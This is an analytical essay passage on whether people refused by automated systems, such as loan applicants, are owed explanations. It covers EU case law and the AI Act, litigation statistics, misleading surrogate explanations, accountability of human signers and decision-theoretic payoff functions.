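Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they consider these cases too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. Whether reasons are worth giving also depends on the cost of giving them. If only 1 refusal in 1,000 rested on a wrong entry, the reasons would still be worth an average of 94 cents to each refused applicant. That may well exceed the cost of adding two figures to a computer-written letter, though it would not justify weeks of work to explain a complex model.

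### What European law requires

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a system automatically makes a significant decision about them. Lawyers long disputed whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that it does.

The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her automatically and judged her creditworthiness insufficient, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). Much like the refused loan applicant, she had reason to suspect a mistake but no way to find it.

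The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states in its heading that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The judgment, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, requires the agency to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. IDPC, the Maltese data protection authority, adds that she must be able to understand which of her personal data were used in the decision.

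The customer has no automatic right to the algorithm. A long formula would be little use to her, and the Court suggested that it may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. But the agency cannot end the matter by claiming a trade secret. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that the agency can give the confidential information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. So the customer gets grounds that she can dispute, and somebody independent can check the record. The GDPR also entitles her to a copy of her data and to the correction of errors, such as a wrong income entry.

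These rules on automated decisions mostly apply when no human has a meaningful part in the decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk AI system's output, even if a person has the final say. Someone whose health, safety or fundamental rights suffer can ask the organisation to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This can apply to lenders' decisions, because systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026).

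An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. It is less clear whether Article 86 was postponed too. It belongs to the Act's provisions on remedies, separate from the requirements for high-risk systems, which suggests that the old date still holds. But it covers only decisions based on systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so a lender could argue that applicants cannot rely on it until the rules for those systems apply in December 2027.

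The GDPR right already applies, but it may change too, since the Commission proposed GDPR amendments in the same package. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that those amendments were still under negotiation when the Omnibus entered into force in July 2026.

### Who wins a challenge?

Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, on matters such as jobs, housing, credit and welfare benefits. Most of the people who had obtained evidence about the system won, and almost none of the others did:

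| Access to evidence about the system | Won | Lost | Ongoing | Share of finished cases won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

All six losses in the top row were cases against online platforms, which US law largely shields from liability for what their users post. Those claimants had examined the algorithm fully and lost anyway. Evidence is therefore of little use if the law doesn't recognise the complaint. (Stewart gives a success rate of 97% for full access without the platform cases, but the counts imply 100%.)

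Stewart attributes the gap between 93% with any access and 9% without mainly to selection. People with strong cases are more likely to go to court, and lawyers are more likely to help them get evidence. The way Stewart chose and coded the cases probably widened the gap. Stewart included regulators' actions if they had ended in a formal finding, a consent decree or a settlement above $50,000, which are largely the outcomes that count as winning. Regulators can also usually obtain evidence. Stewart coded a case as having at least partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is easier for claimants with a good case.

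It is also uncertain how often a lack of evidence was the problem. Stewart names it as the main obstacle in 126 of the 168 cases, but claimants had full access to the evidence in 52 of the 168, so at least 10 cases fall into both groups. Some claimants may have obtained the evidence only after a long dispute. Stewart coded every case alone, so nobody knows whether another researcher would have classified them the same way.

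These figures also concern evidence, which a letter with reasons usually doesn't provide. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of a risk score in a man's sentencing although he could not verify it. Stewart therefore proposes a right to test the system. Without seeing the model's code, an affected person could resubmit her application with one detail changed and see whether the answer changes. The loan applicant could enter €2,400 instead of €1,400, and someone who suspects discrimination could change only her age. In sensitive fields, a licensed representative would run the tests. This might work even when nobody can explain the model, which answers part of Taylor's objection about complexity, but the applicant still could not find out why the lender considers age or income relevant.

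### Reasons that only make a refusal easier to accept

An explanation can make a decision seem fairer without helping anyone to challenge it. In the hotel-review experiment, people followed the AI's verdict more often when the screen highlighted words at random. The participants had little at stake, so someone refused a loan might be harder to satisfy. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a recipient's approval as proof that an explanation works.

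To separate the two effects, an experimenter could put wrong entries into half of a set of mock refusals and assign the wording of the letters at random. These invented results show what to look for:

| | No reason | "Your overall profile did not meet our criteria" | Recorded income and minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the decision fair | 30% | 55% | 55% |
| Appeal when the entry is wrong | 20% | 10% | 70% |
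| Appeal when the entry is right | 20% | 10% | 10% |

People rate the vague letter as fair as the specific one, but it only discourages them from appealing. Those who get it appeal equally often whether or not the lender made a mistake. The letters should be judged by the gap between the last two rows, which compares appeals with and without a mistake, just as the gap between how often people follow right and wrong advice shows whether they can judge an AI.

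Specific reasons can also mislead when they come from a rule that predicts a model's decisions well but is wrong about what caused them. When a model is too complex to describe, computer scientists may build a simpler one with explicit rules and check whether it gives the same answers. Suppose a lender's model refuses people mainly because they live in certain postcodes. Incomes are low in those areas, so the rule "refuse anyone who earns less than €2,000" reproduces 95% of the model's decisions. An applicant who is told that her income was too low may spend a year getting a better-paid job, then be refused again because of her postcode.

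Vredenburgh notes the worry that simple models can give people an illusion of understanding, and cites research by Dimanov and colleagues (2020) on models that conceal unfairness from several explanation methods. Her response depends on what is at stake. When a decision imposes serious harm or withholds something people are entitled to, an institution may not use a procedure so opaque that the people affected can't learn how to comply with its rules. When it distributes benefits, rougher explanations may be enough, as long as everyone is equally well informed.

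### Blaming the person who signs

Accountability also requires someone to answer for the decision, but the person who signed it may not have been able to check it. Suppose the lender has a loan officer sign every refusal, but gives her one minute per file and shows her only the AI's score. If an applicant later proves an income of €2,400, the signature makes the officer appear responsible, although she never saw the payslip and had no time to ask for it.

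The rational benchmark is useful here. When the officer has only the score, her best policy is to follow it, so the benchmark and the baseline are both 920 correct decisions. Blaming her for the 20 wrong entries would judge her by outcome, and the people who designed the data entry, bought the software and set her workload are more responsible. If the lender gave her the payslips and enough time to compare them with the file, the benchmark would rise to 940. It would then be fair to question her about any of those 20 errors that remained.

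Giving only the name of the person who signed a decision can make it look more accountable while drawing attention away from those who controlled it. An explanation meant for accountability should therefore also state what the signer could see, how long she had and whether she was free to disagree.

### Can every purpose become a payoff?

Defenders of the rational-agent standard can reply that researchers can include any purpose of an explanation in the payoff function. This reply worked for learning that brings benefits later, and it works for appeals that correct errors of fact. Guo and colleagues require a definable true state and uncertainty about it. The income entry meets both conditions, because a payslip can show whether the entry is correct and the applicant doesn't know in advance what the lender recorded.

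Now suppose an applicant's income really is €1,400 and she would not have repaid the loan. The refusal was correct, no appeal would succeed, and she can't raise her income. Many people would say that the lender still owes her its reasons. One ground for this is the philosopher Seth Lazar's view, as Taylor describes it, that those who authorise the use of power should be able to determine whether it is being used legitimately. They can't do so if nobody can check the decision, even when it is correct.

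Suppose researchers try to include this duty by giving each explanation a value $d$ and a cost $k$. Let $r$ be 1 if the lender gives reasons and 0 if it doesn't. The total payoff is

$$u(a,s) + (d-k)\,r$$

and the lender should give reasons whenever $d$ is greater than $k$. The state $s$, whether the applicant would repay, has no bearing on that choice, so no information about her could change it. The formula is correct but idle. Somebody decided that reasons are worth more than they cost, and the calculation hands the same judgement back.

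It also makes the duty depend on what an explanation costs. If $d$ is €5 and the cost of an explanation rises from €4 to €6, the lender should stop giving reasons. Vredenburgh considers costs when she asks whether people have a right to explanations at all, since a right can't be too burdensome to honour. Once people have the right, a lender can't deny it to a particular applicant because her explanation would be expensive.

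It is better to represent such a duty as a limit on the available actions. The agent still maximises its expected payoff, but only among policies that give everyone reasons, which yields a second benchmark, $R_{\text{duty}}$. The difference $R - R_{\text{duty}}$ is the expected payoff lost because of the duty. If the best model of any kind gets 930 of 1,000 decisions right and the best one that the lender can explain gets 920, the loss is 10 correct decisions. Cordasco and co-authors argue that we should expect such a conflict in open-ended decisions, where nobody can state the criteria in advance, and that self-advocacy alone therefore can't justify a general right. In the lending example, though, the loss disappears once customers have corrected the 20 wrong entries, because the lender using the explainable model then gets 940 decisions right.

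The benchmark can thus show how large a loss a duty causes, which people need to know before they impose one, but not whether the duty is worth that loss.

Expanding the payoff function to cover every duty would weaken the standard more than admitting this limit would. Any choice is the best one under some payoff function, such as one that gives that choice 1 point and all others 0. A loan officer who refuses everyone with a foreign name would then count as perfectly rational if she valued refusing them enough. To criticise anyone, researchers have to fix the payoffs before they look at the decisions, and they can't let the person they are judging add new ones afterwards.

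In the comments on Jessica Hullman's 2025 post defending decision theory, a reader called Dale granted that one can often specify a payoff function and that an AI may then make better decisions than people do. He still wanted humans to make some decisions, because those who impose losses on others should feel responsible and have to answer for them. Hullman replied that in some professions, such as medical care, feeling the effects of one's decisions may be part of the role. But she expected difficult trade-offs between this and efficiency or minimising harm across a population. She added that many organisations already let bureaucratic rules decide, so AI doesn't always change much.

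Dale answered that her argument seemed to depend on who performs better, which would mean handing over more decisions as AI improves. He was concerned instead with accountability, and gave the example of an analysis that sets the income limit for health insurance subsidies. Some families will lose out under any limit, and he thought that whoever adopts one should remain answerable to those families, even if the analysis finds the best limit. Bureaucracies already dull people's sense of responsibility, but that did not reassure him.

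Hullman is right that accountability can lead to deaths or cost money, and someone who refuses to consider these losses isn't being more humane. But pointing out the trade-off doesn't answer a person who values responsibility for its own sake. Nor does pointing out that automation performs better, since Dale had already granted that. However, Dale objected to automating such decisions, and was happy for people to use decision analysis to inform them. His objection is no reason to reject the benchmark as a measure of how good a decision was.

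A written payoff function can even make it easier to hold people to account. Andrew Gelman, the statistician who runs the blog, pointed out in the same discussion that institutions have to justify their decisions, and that a formal analysis makes their assumptions visible. Suppose the lender publishes that it considers a default five times as bad as refusing a good borrower. It should then refuse anyone whose risk of default is above one in six (about 17%). An applicant with a 20% risk would be refused, but if the ratio were three to one, the limit would be 25% and she would get the loan. She can therefore contest the ratio as well as her income, and ask whoever chose it at the lender to defend it.
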